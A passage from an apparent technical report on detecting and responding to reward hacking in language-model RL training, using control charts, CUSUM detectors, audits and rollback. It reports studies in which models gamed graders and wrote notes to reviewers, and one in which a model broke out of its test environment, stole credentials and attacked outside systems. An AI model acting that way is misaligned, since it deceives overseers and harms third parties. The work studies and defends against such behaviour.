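Its performance also depends on a long stable period before the change, which *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) calls the learning time. *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (Ross, 2013) starts monitoring only after the twentieth observation, because changes are hard to detect with fewer. In Prime Intellect's experiments, two of the planted words had reached half of all stories by step 18, before monitoring would have started with one observation per step. Sampling the starting policy before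 the first update would again help, because it would give a baseline unaffected by training. Twenty batches of 256 would require 5,120 rollouts.

### The danger of an adaptive baseline

Another way to cope with drift is to update the baseline with recent data. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a baseline for English hospitals that is reset every year using the latest ten years of data. Hospital mortality keeps falling, so an old baseline would set the expected number of deaths too high and hide a deterioration. In a training run, however, a baseline that updates every few steps can adjust to the hacking itself and hide it.

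Let $x_t$ be the hack rate in percent and let the baseline be a moving average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.1:

$$B_t = 0.9\,B_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t.$$

If the hack rate climbs by $s$ points at every step, the expected gap $d_t = x_t - B_t$ follows $d_t = 0.9\,(d_{t-1} + s)$, which settles at $9s$. A climb of 0.05 points per step therefore produces an expected gap of at most 0.45 points. At a hack rate of 1%, the measured rate in a batch of 256 has a standard deviation of 0.62 points, so a conventional three-sigma limit lies about 1.9 points above the baseline, more than four times the expected gap.

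After 400 steps the hack rate would have risen from 1% to 21% without the expected gap ever approaching the limit. The limit also widens as the baseline rises. At a hack rate of 10%, it is 5.6 points. The chart then raises an alarm on roughly 0.3% of batches, only about twice as often as it would for a perfectly steady process, so any alarm would be mostly due to chance.

The moving baseline is at fault, because the same limit above a fixed baseline of 1% would catch the same climb after about 37 steps. A CUSUM designed for a jump from 1% to 3%, with a threshold of 6.9, would raise an alarm at about step 26, when the hack rate is 2.3%. Growth was this slow in CHERRL's fixed-layout run, where the shortcut took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers, or about 0.07 percentage points per step. When growth is faster, the moving baseline causes less delay. On an S-curve that starts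 at 1% and has a growth rate of 0.225 per step, it delays the alarm by only one or two steps.

Epidemiologists use a partial remedy. The EARS disease-surveillance algorithms compare each day's cases with a recent seven-day average. One version, C1, uses the seven days just before the current one. Another, C2, also averages seven days but skips the two most recent, a gap that *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* calls a guard band. This keeps an outbreak's first days from raising the baseline for the next days. The formulas in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* imply that C1's baseline lags the current day by four days on average and C2's by six. On the slow climb, switching from C1 to C2 would widen the difference between the current value and the baseline only from 0.2 to 0.3 points. Reaching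 the 1.9-point limit would take an average lag of 37 steps, and with a baseline that old, 37 steps of ordinary learning would also be flagged as a change.

### Models of gradual change

A detector can also model the ramp directly. Browne (2022), in *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, warns that detectors which estimate their baseline as they go can lose it, because the early part of a slow transition gradually retunes the estimate. The proposed model lets each parameter $\theta$ of the process move at its own rate:

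$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \nu + \gamma\,\omega_t.$$

Here $\nu$ is the average change per step, $\omega_t$ is standard normal noise and $\gamma$ sets its size. The rate changes at each change point, and a hidden state indicates which type of movement is under way. On synthetic data and on brain recordings from epileptic seizures, Browne found that the model detected gradual change faster and more accurately than conventional change-point models.

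For a training run, the hidden states might be "steady", "learning" and "hacking". Engineers would have to specify in advance a plausible range for how fast the flagged share changes in each state. If learning and hacking can both raise the share by 0.1 points per step, the model will detect the rise but cannot attribute it to one or the other.

Detectors designed for sudden changes also respond to gradual ones, but later. The CUSUM that takes 26 steps to detect the slow climb would take about two after a sudden jump to 3%. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, observed a similar lag when they slowly added noise to the images that a fixed classifier had to label. The classifier's average error since the start passed the permitted level at time 600, and two detectors designed without assumptions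 about the shape of the change raised alarms at about 760 and 800.

### When the monitor's accuracy changes

If the monitor's error rates were constant, a rise in the flagged share would have to come from hacks. Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, build a detector on that assumption. Their example is an outbreak of dengue fever. More patients have the disease, but the symptoms of those who have it and of those who don't stay the same. If a classifier gives case $x$ a probability $A(x)$ of being positive, and the share of positives rises from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$, the likelihood ratio is

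$$\left(\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} - \frac{1-\pi_1}{1-\pi_0}\right)A(x) + \frac{1-\pi_1}{1-\pi_0}.$$

If the hack rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, a rollout that certainly contains a hack has a likelihood ratio of 4, one with a 10% probability of containing a hack has a ratio of 1.29, and a certainly honest one has a ratio of 0.985. A CUSUM can add up the logarithms of these ratios, so the detector uses the monitor's uncertainty instead of discarding it by applying a cut-off.

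Training undermines the assumption because it changes what honest responses look like and, later, what hacks look like. Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze their monitor's weights, which keeps the monitor the same, but the text it reads still changes. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), which describes another activation-based monitor, lists stability under such shifts as one of its limitations.

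The remedy is to keep checking the monitor against reliable labels. Zhang and colleagues combine the two sources of information in one estimate. Suppose a careful audit labels $n$ randomly chosen rollouts with $z_i$ (1 for a hack), and the monitor's label is $m$ for every rollout, including $N$ that nobody audits. The estimated hack rate is

$$\hat{h} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z_i - \eta\,m_i\right).$$

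The first term is the monitor's output, scaled by a weight $\eta$, and the second corrects it using the audited rollouts. If engineers choose $\eta$ from earlier data only, the estimate is right on average, no matter how inaccurate the monitor becomes.

An unbiased estimate of the hack rate can still be imprecise. Suppose a batch has 16 audited rollouts and 240 others, the hack rate is 2%, and the monitor catches 80% of hacks and flags 5% of honest rollouts. The audit alone estimates the hack rate with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The best value of $\eta$, about 0.23, reduces this to 3.2 points, and full reliance on the monitor ($\eta = 1$) raises it to 5.9. When hacks are rare and the monitor is mediocre, almost all the reliable information comes from the audit, and engineers must combine data from many training steps to detect a change.

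In a language-model experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with one labeled and 15 unlabeled answers per step, better labelers led to earlier alarms. The true average error passed its limit at step 280, and the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest labeler and step 450 with GPT-4.1. Their standard setting allows a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so stricter settings would take longer to raise an alarm.

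A simpler approach is to chart the average difference between two scorers:

$$G_t = \text{mean proxy reward} - \text{mean stricter score}.$$

Subtracting one score from the other cancels improvements that both scorers recognise, which is how CHERRL's two judges expose a planted bonus. But honest progress cancels completely only if it raises both scores by the same amount. In the example with two sets of tests, the difference rose from 4% to 6% through learning alone. Dividing it by the share of programs that pass the grader would have shown a fall from 20% to 10% and avoided the false alarm. No single ratio is safe in every case, because harder exercises can also raise the share of honest near-misses.

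### Reference runs with the loophole closed

The most direct way to learn what a run would look like without hacking is to perform one. Engineers start a second run from the same model, with the same prompts in the same order, but with the loophole closed. They then chart the difference

$$D_t = x_t^{\text{open}} - x_t^{\text{closed}}.$$

Comparing the two runs cancels out changes caused by the prompts and by learning that both runs share. It also cancels out changes in the monitor's accuracy, provided honest responses develop the same way in both runs.

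*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison using the model's weights. It measures how similar the main direction of the weight changes is at checkpoints 20 and 80, where higher values mean greater similarity. The clean run averaged about 0.8 in nearly all parts of the network, and the hacking run averaged about 0.2 lower. The contrast is encouraging, but comparing two checkpoints does not give a false-alarm rate, and a legitimate change of strategy could also change the direction.

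The direction of a policy's drift may still be more informative than its distance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that a policy can exploit a small flaw, such as a judge's bias toward flattery, while barely changing its overall distance from its starting point. If a policy goes from using a flattering phrase in 1% of its answers to using it in all of them and changes nothing else, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats per answer. Ordinary learning that shifts each of 500 tokens by an average of 0.02 nats produces a divergence of 10 nats per answer, so an alarm on total distance would respond more strongly to the learning than to the hacking.

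Reference runs double the amount of training, and an engineer who knows how to close the loophole would normally train only on the version without it. They make sense when closing the loophole is affordable in a smaller run but too expensive at full scale, for example because a human would have to review every program.

Another difficulty is that training runs vary with the recipe and between repeats, as in the experiments by Deng and colleagues. A reference run is therefore specific to its recipe, and one is not enough to show how far two clean runs normally drift apart. Suppose there are $k$ reference runs. If a new clean run is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, the chance that its largest excursion exceeds all of theirs is $1/(k+1)$. Reducing this to 5% requires 19 reference runs, which is realistic only for small models.

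### Ignoring harmless shifts

Since some drift is inevitable, engineers may prefer an alarm that ignores it up to a point. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should respond to a rise in errors and not to every change in the data. They fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in advance and test whether the average error rate since monitoring began exceeds the original rate by more than that:

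$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} R_i > R_0 + \varepsilon.$$

$R_i$ is the expected error rate at step $i$, which here is the hack rate. The detector computes an upper confidence bound $U_0$ for the original rate and a lower bound $L_t$ for the average, and raises an alarm when $L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon$. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level even if the error rate drifts. The method needs reliable labels for at least some of the data.

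The average since the start responds slowly to change. If the hack rate jumps by 20 points after 200 clean steps and the tolerance is 5 points, the average takes another 67 steps to exceed the tolerance, even with perfect labels. To get around this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then becomes one about average run length.

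A wider band also delays detection. A hack that follows an S-curve, starting at 0.5% and growing at 0.225 per step, takes about 11 steps to cross a 5-point band. A hack that grows by 0.05 points per step takes 100. A narrower band would respond sooner but might not contain the drift from ordinary learning, which can be measured only on clean runs.

Two related methods define harmless shifts differently. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to changes in the inputs. In a test on medical spending data, where the population changed after 500 cases but the predictions stayed reliable, a standard chart raised unnecessary alarms and the adaptive one did not. This method suits a change of prompts better than it suits learning, which is meant to change how the policy responds to the same prompt. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) sets a tolerated shift and a larger one that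 merits action, then weighs the evidence for the second against the first. Its guarantee covers shifts in the mean of normally distributed data with constant variance. A measured hack rate does not have constant variance, because its standard deviation more than doubles when the rate rises from 1% to 5%.

A tolerance band classifies changes only by size, so a 3-point rise caused by honest near-misses is classified the same way as one caused by hacks unless the labels separate them.

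### Why the reward curve cannot settle the question

Some of this ambiguity remains however good the detector is. Suppose two explanations of a run, one with hacking and one without, assign the same probability to every possible record of the monitored data. Any detector that reads only those data must then raise an alarm equally often under both, so if it catches 90% of such hacking runs, it also stops 90% of the corresponding healthy ones. Statisticians call the two explanations unidentifiable. For example, a detector can't determine the mix of honest and hacked passes from a rising pass rate alone, even with more rollouts or longer records.

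Adding a monitor does not remove the problem by itself. The share of rollouts it flags depends on the hack rate, its catch rate and its false-positive rate, so the flagged share alone can't determine all three. All three rows below give a flagged share of 6.5%.

| Hack rate | Hacks caught | Honest rollouts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 6.5% |
| 2% | 80% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% |

Engineers can choose among the rows by which assumption they are willing to make, such as that the monitor's error rates haven't changed since they last measured them. Evans and G'Sell consider making some such assumption standard, since arbitrary changes in complex data may be impossible to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas call such assumptions unverifiable and often unrealistic. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) reports strong detection with controlled false alarms in its experiments.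 Zhang and colleagues object, however, that methods without labels depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to validate. In their test with gradually noisier images, a different label-free monitor never raised an alarm.

The alternative is to measure true reward independently of the grader, and a small sample is enough when hacking is common. Suppose 60% of programs pass the tests, with 35% being honest solutions and 25% hacks. An engineer who reads eight passing programs chosen at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one hack. If only 2% of all programs were hacks and the pass rate were the same, the engineer would have to read about 90 passing programs for a 95% chance. The engineer must also judge the programs by a standard independent of the grader's.

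## When an alarm should stop the run

After an alarm, engineers have to decide whether to stop the run, investigate or carry on. Factories have faced the same decision since Shewhart's first charts, and much of what they learned applies to training. But training is meant to change the policy, whereas a factory tries to make the same product every day. A developer may also perform a large run only once, unlike a production line, which repeats its work thousands of times.

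### Rules from the factory

Shewhart's charts separate common-cause variation, which is built into the process, from variation with an assignable cause, such as a worn tool, that an engineer can find and remove. In a training run, common causes include the random choice of prompts in a batch and the randomness in the policy's responses. A broken test environment or a loophole in the grader is an assignable cause. But while a tool wears out during production, a loophole is often there from the first step, and the hack grows because training works as designed. Engineers who look only for something that changed just before the alarm may therefore miss the loophole.

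Some alarms need no correction to the process. NIST's handbook page *Remedial actions* lists chance, a measurement glitch and a recording error as causes of such alarms, and advises discarding the measurement in each case. The equivalents in training are an unlucky batch, a crashed test container and a logging fault. If the crashed container also produced rewards, discarding the measurement isn't enough, because the policy has already learned from them.

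Before quality engineers monitor a process, they collect past data, look for outliers and work out what normal operation looks like. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, argue that most of the learning happens in this set-up phase. For a training run, the past data could include samples from the starting policy, logs of earlier runs and small runs with the loophole closed. In a factory, engineers also delete outliers from the baseline if their cause is known and can be removed, which is safe because one faulty part has no effect on the next. In a training run, deleting the steps where a hack appeared doesn't remove its effect from the later data, because those steps helped to train the policy that produced it.

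The set-up phase is also the time to write an action plan. According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, the plan should specify what staff do after an alarm, which may be stopping the process entirely or just watching it more closely. For a training run, it could name who reads the flagged rollouts, how many they read and what finding would justify stopping the run. Settling this in advance probably matters more in training than in most factories, because halting a large run is expensive and the people who decide may be under pressure to continue.

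Without a plan, engineers may also adjust the process whenever a number looks bad, which quality engineers call tampering. Suppose a machine's errors are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$. If the operator corrects the setting by the full size of every error, the next part's error is the new random error minus the previous one, and the variance doubles to $2\sigma^2$. In a training run with a steady hack rate of 1%, the measured rate in a batch of 256 typically moves by 0.6 percentage points by chance. An engineer who changes the learning rate or the prompt mix after each rise would mostly be reacting to noise, and each change would also alter the detector's baseline. Still, waiting does more harm in training than in a factory, because each further step reinforces the hack if it is real.

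Adding alarm rules also makes false alarms more likely. A chart that raises an alarm when a point is more than three standard deviations from the mean has an average run length of about 370 points for normally distributed data. Many factories add a rule that raises an alarm after nine consecutive points on the same side of the mean, which happens by chance about once every 511 points. With both rules, the average run length falls to about 215, and the chance of a false alarm in a clean 400-step run rises from 66% to 84%. The second rule is especially unsuited to training, because ordinary learning can easily keep nine consecutive points on one side of an old mean.

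Charting every training environment separately produces more false alarms. Bzik (2024) notes in *Statistical process control charts* that a single fault can also set off many alarms by moving several measurements at once. If only one environment's chart raises an alarm, a local loophole is a likely cause. If fifty do so within a few steps, the policy's style or the monitor's accuracy may have changed, or a hack may have spread between environments.

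### Setting the threshold from costs

Researchers often design charts for an average run length of 200 or 370, but Zwetsloot and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the costs of false and missed alarms. Acheson Duncan developed a cost-based method for control charts in 1956, and Thomas Lorenzen and Lonnie Vance generalised it in 1986. A much simplified version for a training run uses the cost of a false alarm ($C_F$), the cost of each step of delay ($C_d$), the chance that hacking begins at any given step ($h$), and the information per step ($D$).

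If the detector's threshold is $b$, its average run length is roughly $e^b$ and its delay roughly $b/D$. The expected cost for each clean step is then

$$J(b) = C_F\,e^{-b} + h\,C_d\,\frac{b}{D}.$$

The first term is the cost of false alarms, which shrinks as the threshold rises. The second is the cost of late detection, which grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best threshold:

$$b^* = \ln\frac{C_F\,D}{h\,C_d}.$$

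Suppose a false alarm is as bad as losing 50 steps of training, hacking begins about once in 300 clean steps, and the monitor provides 0.3 nats per step, like the mediocre monitor described earlier. The table gives the best settings for different values of $C_d$, again measured in steps of training. The last column shows the share of alarms that would be real, calculated from the rates of onsets and false alarms.

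| Cost of a step of delay | Best average run length | Delay (steps) | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 28 | 94% |
| 5 | 900 | 23 | 75% |
| 20 | 225 | 18 | 43% |
| 100 | 45 | 13 | 13% |

Raising the penalty for delay, $C_d$, from 1 to 20 shortens the best delay only from 28 steps to 18. Improving the monitor shortens it far more. With perfect labels and 3.29 nats per step, the best delay is 3.3 steps when $C_d$ is 1 and 2.4 steps when it is 20. A developer who worries about late detection should therefore usually improve the monitor before lowering the threshold.

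When delay is heavily penalized, it makes sense to accept that most alarms will be false. At $C_d = 20$, more than half are false even at the best threshold. In this model, the share of alarms that are real depends only on $C_F$, $C_d$ and $D$, because the best threshold rises as the chance of onset falls.

The simple formula overstates these delays. A standard refinement gives 21 and 11 steps instead of 28 and 18, with nearly the same average run lengths, but the difference between the two delays is still about ten steps.

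$h$ is hard to estimate. At 1 in 300, about 74% of 400-step runs would begin to hack. If only 20% did, $h$ would be about 1 in 1,800 and the best delay would be six steps longer. The 325 runs logged by Deng and colleagues could be used to estimate $h$ and how the chance of onset changes during a run. But those runs contained planted loopholes, so the estimates would probably be too high for environments that engineers have already checked.

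The formula also minimises the average cost over many repetitions, which suits a factory better than a developer with one large run. A developer who could not tolerate one very late detection might prefer a lower threshold than the formula gives. $C_d$ is also unlikely to stay constant, since the number of hacks per step grows during the delay.

### What a late alarm costs

If hacking only wasted computation, $C_d$ would be about 1, because each late step would have to be repeated. $C_d$ is higher if hacking also teaches the model to misbehave in other ways, and the evidence on that is mixed.

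MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to hack in Anthropic's production coding environments then behaved badly in unrelated tests, including ones for sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. The models had learned about the hacks beforehand, from either synthetic documents or the prompt. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026) repeated the experiment on four openly available models, using programming problems and three known exploits. These models hacked consistently in most settings, but their broader misalignment was uneven.

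In the experiments with synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The average misalignment score in the hacking runs ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of it came from a test in which the model could frame a colleague, where rates ranged from 15% to 65%. These averages appear to be the sum of four test results divided by six, so the mean of the four tests in the worst run would be 19%. Compared with models trained with the exploits disabled, the rise was clear for the larger Olmo model but less so for the smaller one, whose comparison run had also drifted towards misalignment. In two of the four models, the documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning.

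In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding environments without first describing the exploits. Both models learned to hack frequently and also hacked in some unfamiliar environments, but training produced essentially no other misbehaviour on the tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the models learned a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition, though they acknowledge that their training may have been too weak to produce one. In a comment on their post, an OpenAI researcher notes that the company found no sign of a misaligned persona in its own model's reasoning.

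The most worrying result comes from *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key. The checkpoint from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. But the trained model appeared aligned in tests without an obvious grader, so a developer who caught hacking late could not rely on ordinary alignment tests to measure the damage.

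None of these results gives a value for $C_d$. Qi and colleagues deliberately filled a large-scale run with hackable environments, a much heavier exposure than a 20-step delay would cause. Golechha and colleagues measured misalignment throughout one run, but their other results come from a single checkpoint chosen just after hacking peaked. A better experiment would measure how misalignment grows with each step after onset, using many checkpoints from several runs.

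Engineers can still use the formula when $C_d$ is uncertain by inserting its average, because the expected cost once hacking begins is proportional to $C_d$. An engineer who thinks there is a 20% chance that $C_d$ is 20, and that it is otherwise 1, should use 4.8. The best average run length is then about 940 steps, with a delay of 23 steps.

### Stopping without a monitor

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stopping rule that relies on a bound on how much the proxy and the true reward can differ. The rule needs no monitor and no examples of hacking.

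They describe a policy by a list of numbers, $\eta$, that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. If the proxy is written as a list $R$ of rewards for the same actions, the expected proxy reward $J$ is the sum of the products, $\eta \cdot R$. Both the proxy and the unknown true reward are then directions in the same space, and $\theta$ is the largest angle that the engineer thinks could separate them. The rule stops training at the first policy $i$ for which

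$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert,$$

where $R$ includes only the differences in reward that a policy can affect. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour. It is largest when behaviour moves straight in the proxy's direction, and it falls when limits on what the policy can do push the path sideways. Once the path is more than $90^\circ - \theta$ away from the proxy's direction, some true reward within the permitted angle would decrease. With $\theta = 30^\circ$, the rule stops when the gain falls below half its maximum.

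Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping there avoids a fall in true reward. If the gain per unit of change keeps shrinking during training, the stopping point also has the best worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. Otherwise, training may stop at a poorer point, but the rule still prevents a fall. The bound on the angle matters more, because if the true angle exceeds $\theta$, the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

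The tests of the early-stopping rule used small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without early stopping, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the other 80.7% of experiments, there was no fall to prevent, so any reward lost by stopping early brought no benefit.

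For language models, the main obstacle is the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose a programming exercise takes a single response, and only a tiny fraction of all possible responses pass the grader. If as many responses pass by hacking as by solving the exercise, the angle is about 45 degrees. If hacks outnumber honest solutions by 99 to 1, it is about 84 degrees, and the rule would stop training almost immediately. These counts include even responses the policy is very unlikely to write, so engineers would need to know how many exploits exist before anyone has found them. They would also need to estimate $\eta$ from rollouts, which Karwowski and colleagues warn may be expensive and noisy.

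The authors also suggest using the rule to identify when training needs more information about the true reward. That seems more practical than stopping the run entirely, since an expert could examine a sample of responses and training could continue if they were sound.

### Responses short of stopping

Checking more rollouts is usually the response to an alarm that takes the least compute, and it also allows the alarm to be set to go off earlier. Suppose engineers generate 1,280 extra rollouts, five batches' worth, and stop the run only if a careful review confirms the hacking. Leaving aside the effort of the review, a false alarm now uses up the equivalent of 5 steps instead of 50. With $C_d = 1$, the best average run length falls from 4,500 to 450 steps, and the delay falls from 28 steps to about 20.

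The check can be accurate even when the monitor is poor. The sample would contain six or seven hacks on average at a clean hack rate of 0.5%, and about 26 at a rate of 2%. If the reviewers label every rollout correctly and the rollouts are independent, stopping at 14 or more hacks gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time in either case. For subtler hacks, the reviewers' mistakes would limit the check's accuracy.

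Pausing the run during the check prevents further updates from reinforcing the hack, but leaves the hardware idle unless the developer can use it for something else. In the earlier table, an alarm at $C_d = 20$ has a 43% chance of being real, so each further step of training has an expected cost of about 8.6, compared with at most 1 for an idle step. When hacking only wastes computation, there is little reason to pause.

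If the alarm comes from one environment, engineers can remove that environment and continue training on the others. Deng and colleagues provide some support for this approach. They used their simulator to predict which prompts contribute disproportionately to hacking, and acting on those predictions in real runs delayed hacking and improved honest performance. However, they chose their interventions before training, whereas removing an environment midway does not undo what the policy has already learned there.

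Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes signs of reward hacking in the reinforcement learning of its model Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies. It had learned this in environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer, but it also did it on tasks that didn't mention one. It also added disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Removing the original environments would have left these habits in the model, so Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

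Engineers can also change the reward or the prompt and let the run continue. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties for flagged rollouts with inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or requests the hack so that the model doesn't learn to associate hacking with disobedience. Models trained with the best interventions performed as well as models trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. But penalties make the monitor part of the reward, which weakens it as an independent alarm. Inoculation prompting also doesn't reliably prevent hacking. In tests by Golechha and colleagues, the model learned to hack with all six versions of the prompt, and it learned soonest when the prompt requested the hack.

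An intervention can also seem to work and then fail. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a strongly worded instruction against hacking, and the hack rate fell but soon rose again. In a long run by Golechha and colleagues, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and it then learned to hack again more robustly. After any response short of a rollback, it therefore makes sense to keep the detector more sensitive than usual. One industrial method is to restart the CUSUM halfway to its threshold instead of at zero, which would roughly halve the delay before a second alarm but somewhat raise the risk of a false one.

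### Pauses and reviews at Anthropic

Anthropic's experience suggests that reviewing alarms can become a bottleneck. By spring 2026, the company was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide about each one the automated review flagged. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass it again. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. A freeze like this gives engineers a stable process to examine, much as the set-up phase does in a factory.

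After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier to detect escape attempts, designed so that training would not reward the model for evading detection. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand.

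To find rare events in its later assessment of those incidents, Anthropic ran a lightweight first scan of about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning, and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The most serious incident involved biased reasoning, in which the model explained away evidence that its actions had real effects. Anthropic found examples of this reasoning in training, but their rate did not increase during the runs, so an onset detector would have had no change to detect. The company's audits before release also gave no warning of misalignment this severe, so later tests may not catch what a training alarm misses.

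Anthropic reports that its reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. If reviewers wrongly dismissed half of all real alarms and the detector restarted from zero each time, the average delay would double, from 28 steps to 56 in the first row of the earlier table. Low thresholds make reviewers more inclined to dismiss real alarms, because they get used to false ones. To reduce this risk, an action plan can require a minimum number of careful checks before anyone closes an alarm and state what share of alarms reviewers should expect to be real.

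## How far to roll back and what rollback leaves in place

Engineers who roll back training must choose a checkpoint to resume from. The last one before the alarm is usually too late, because the detector takes several steps of hacking to reach its threshold. Engineers therefore have to estimate when the hacking began. They also need a reason to expect the policy to behave differently when training resumes.

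### Dating the change after an alarm

The CUSUM that raised the alarm also estimates when the change happened. Its total climbs after a change, so the last step with a total of zero is a natural estimate of the last clean step. In the earlier example, four batches with one, two, five and six hacks gave totals of 0, 0, 3.12 and 7.64. The last zero is at the second batch, so the estimated change is at the third.

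This is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the change point that makes the observed record most probable. If $\ell_i$ is the log-likelihood ratio of batch $i$ and the alarm comes at step $n$, the estimate is

$$\hat\nu = \arg\max_{t \le n}\;\sum_{i=t}^{n} \ell_i.$$

Xie and colleagues explain that a plain running sum of the evidence tends to fall before the change and rise after it, so it is lowest near the change. The CUSUM's total is the current sum minus its lowest value so far.

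The same sums show how firm the estimate is. In the example, a change at the third batch makes the record about three times as probable as a change at the second would, 23 times as probable as one at the fourth, and 36 times as probable as one at the first. An engineer could almost rule out the first and fourth batches, but not the second.

*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) turns such comparisons into a set of steps that contains the true change point with a chosen probability. The method tests each candidate step for evidence that the change came earlier or later, and keeps the candidates that the tests don't reject. In simulations where the mean of normal data shifted by one standard deviation, a CUSUM raised its alarm about 13 observations after the change. The 90% sets contained 9 to 12 steps on average, so the uncertainty about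 the start was nearly as large as the delay.

For shifts of 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations, the sets contained between 23 and 35 steps. Yanhong Wu's 2007 method starts from the last step at which the CUSUM was zero, then adds some earlier steps and any later ones at which the CUSUM was still low. In the same simulations, its sets were slightly larger but contained the true change point 77% to 84% of the time, below the intended 90%.

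In these simulations, the size of the narrowest sets was roughly 4.2 to 4.8 divided by the information per observation. If that pattern held for a training run, a monitor providing 0.3 nats per step would leave a range of about 15 steps, and one with perfect labels and 3.29 nats per step would leave one or two steps.

The stated probability applies only when the alarm is real. In the simulations with the smaller shifts and a change at observation 500, the sets contained the change point about 90% of the time after a real alarm but only 51% to 55% of the time overall, because in roughly 40% of trials the detector had raised a false alarm before anything changed. Engineers should therefore confirm the hacking before they date it, since the CUSUM's last zero before an alarm gives an onset date even when the alarm is false.

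If hacking increases gradually, the estimated onset is too late. A CUSUM designed for a jump in the flagged share from 1% to 50%, as in the earlier example, tends to rise only once about 14% of rollouts are hacks. With log-odds growth of 0.22 per step, that happens 13 steps after the hack rate passes 1%, so the CUSUM's last zero, used as the onset estimate, can be 13 steps too late even without noise. Fitting a growth curve to the flagged share reduces this error if the curve has the right shape.

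### From a date to a checkpoint

Engineers can roll back only to a saved checkpoint. In the experiments in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), the gap between checkpoints was 2, 5 or 10 steps, and it was smaller in environments where training converged more suddenly. At a growth rate of 0.22 per step, the odds of hacking multiply ninefold in ten steps. A checkpoint saved ten steps after the hack rate passed 1% would therefore hold a policy with a hack rate of about 8%. Returning to a checkpoint saved ten steps before that point would discard ten extra steps of training.

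It is safer to return to the last checkpoint before the earliest plausible onset. Suppose the alarm comes at step 216, the last zero is at step 200, and the 90% set for the onset runs from step 193 to step 207. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the engineers would return to step 190 and discard 26 steps, ten more than if they returned to the last zero.

Engineers may want to delete some checkpoints to save storage. For its analysis, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* selects a checkpoint whenever the reward has risen by at least 0.05 since the last one selected, and always includes the one with the highest reward. This works for studying how hacking changes as reward rises, but it would be a risky way to decide which checkpoints to keep. The average reward can stay level while hacks replace honest solutions, and the rule might then keep no checkpoints from that period.

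Engineers can also search the saved checkpoints more directly. They draw 1,000 fresh rollouts from a checkpoint halfway through the suspect period, review them strictly, and then move to an earlier or later checkpoint depending on how many hacks they find. With 20 checkpoints, this takes at most five samples, or about 20 batches' worth of rollouts. The search can fail if the hack rate falls after rising. In Wu and Tang's experiments, attempts to rewrite the tests declined and later returned, so a search could settle on a checkpoint from the lull and miss the earlier attempts.

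### What to quarantine

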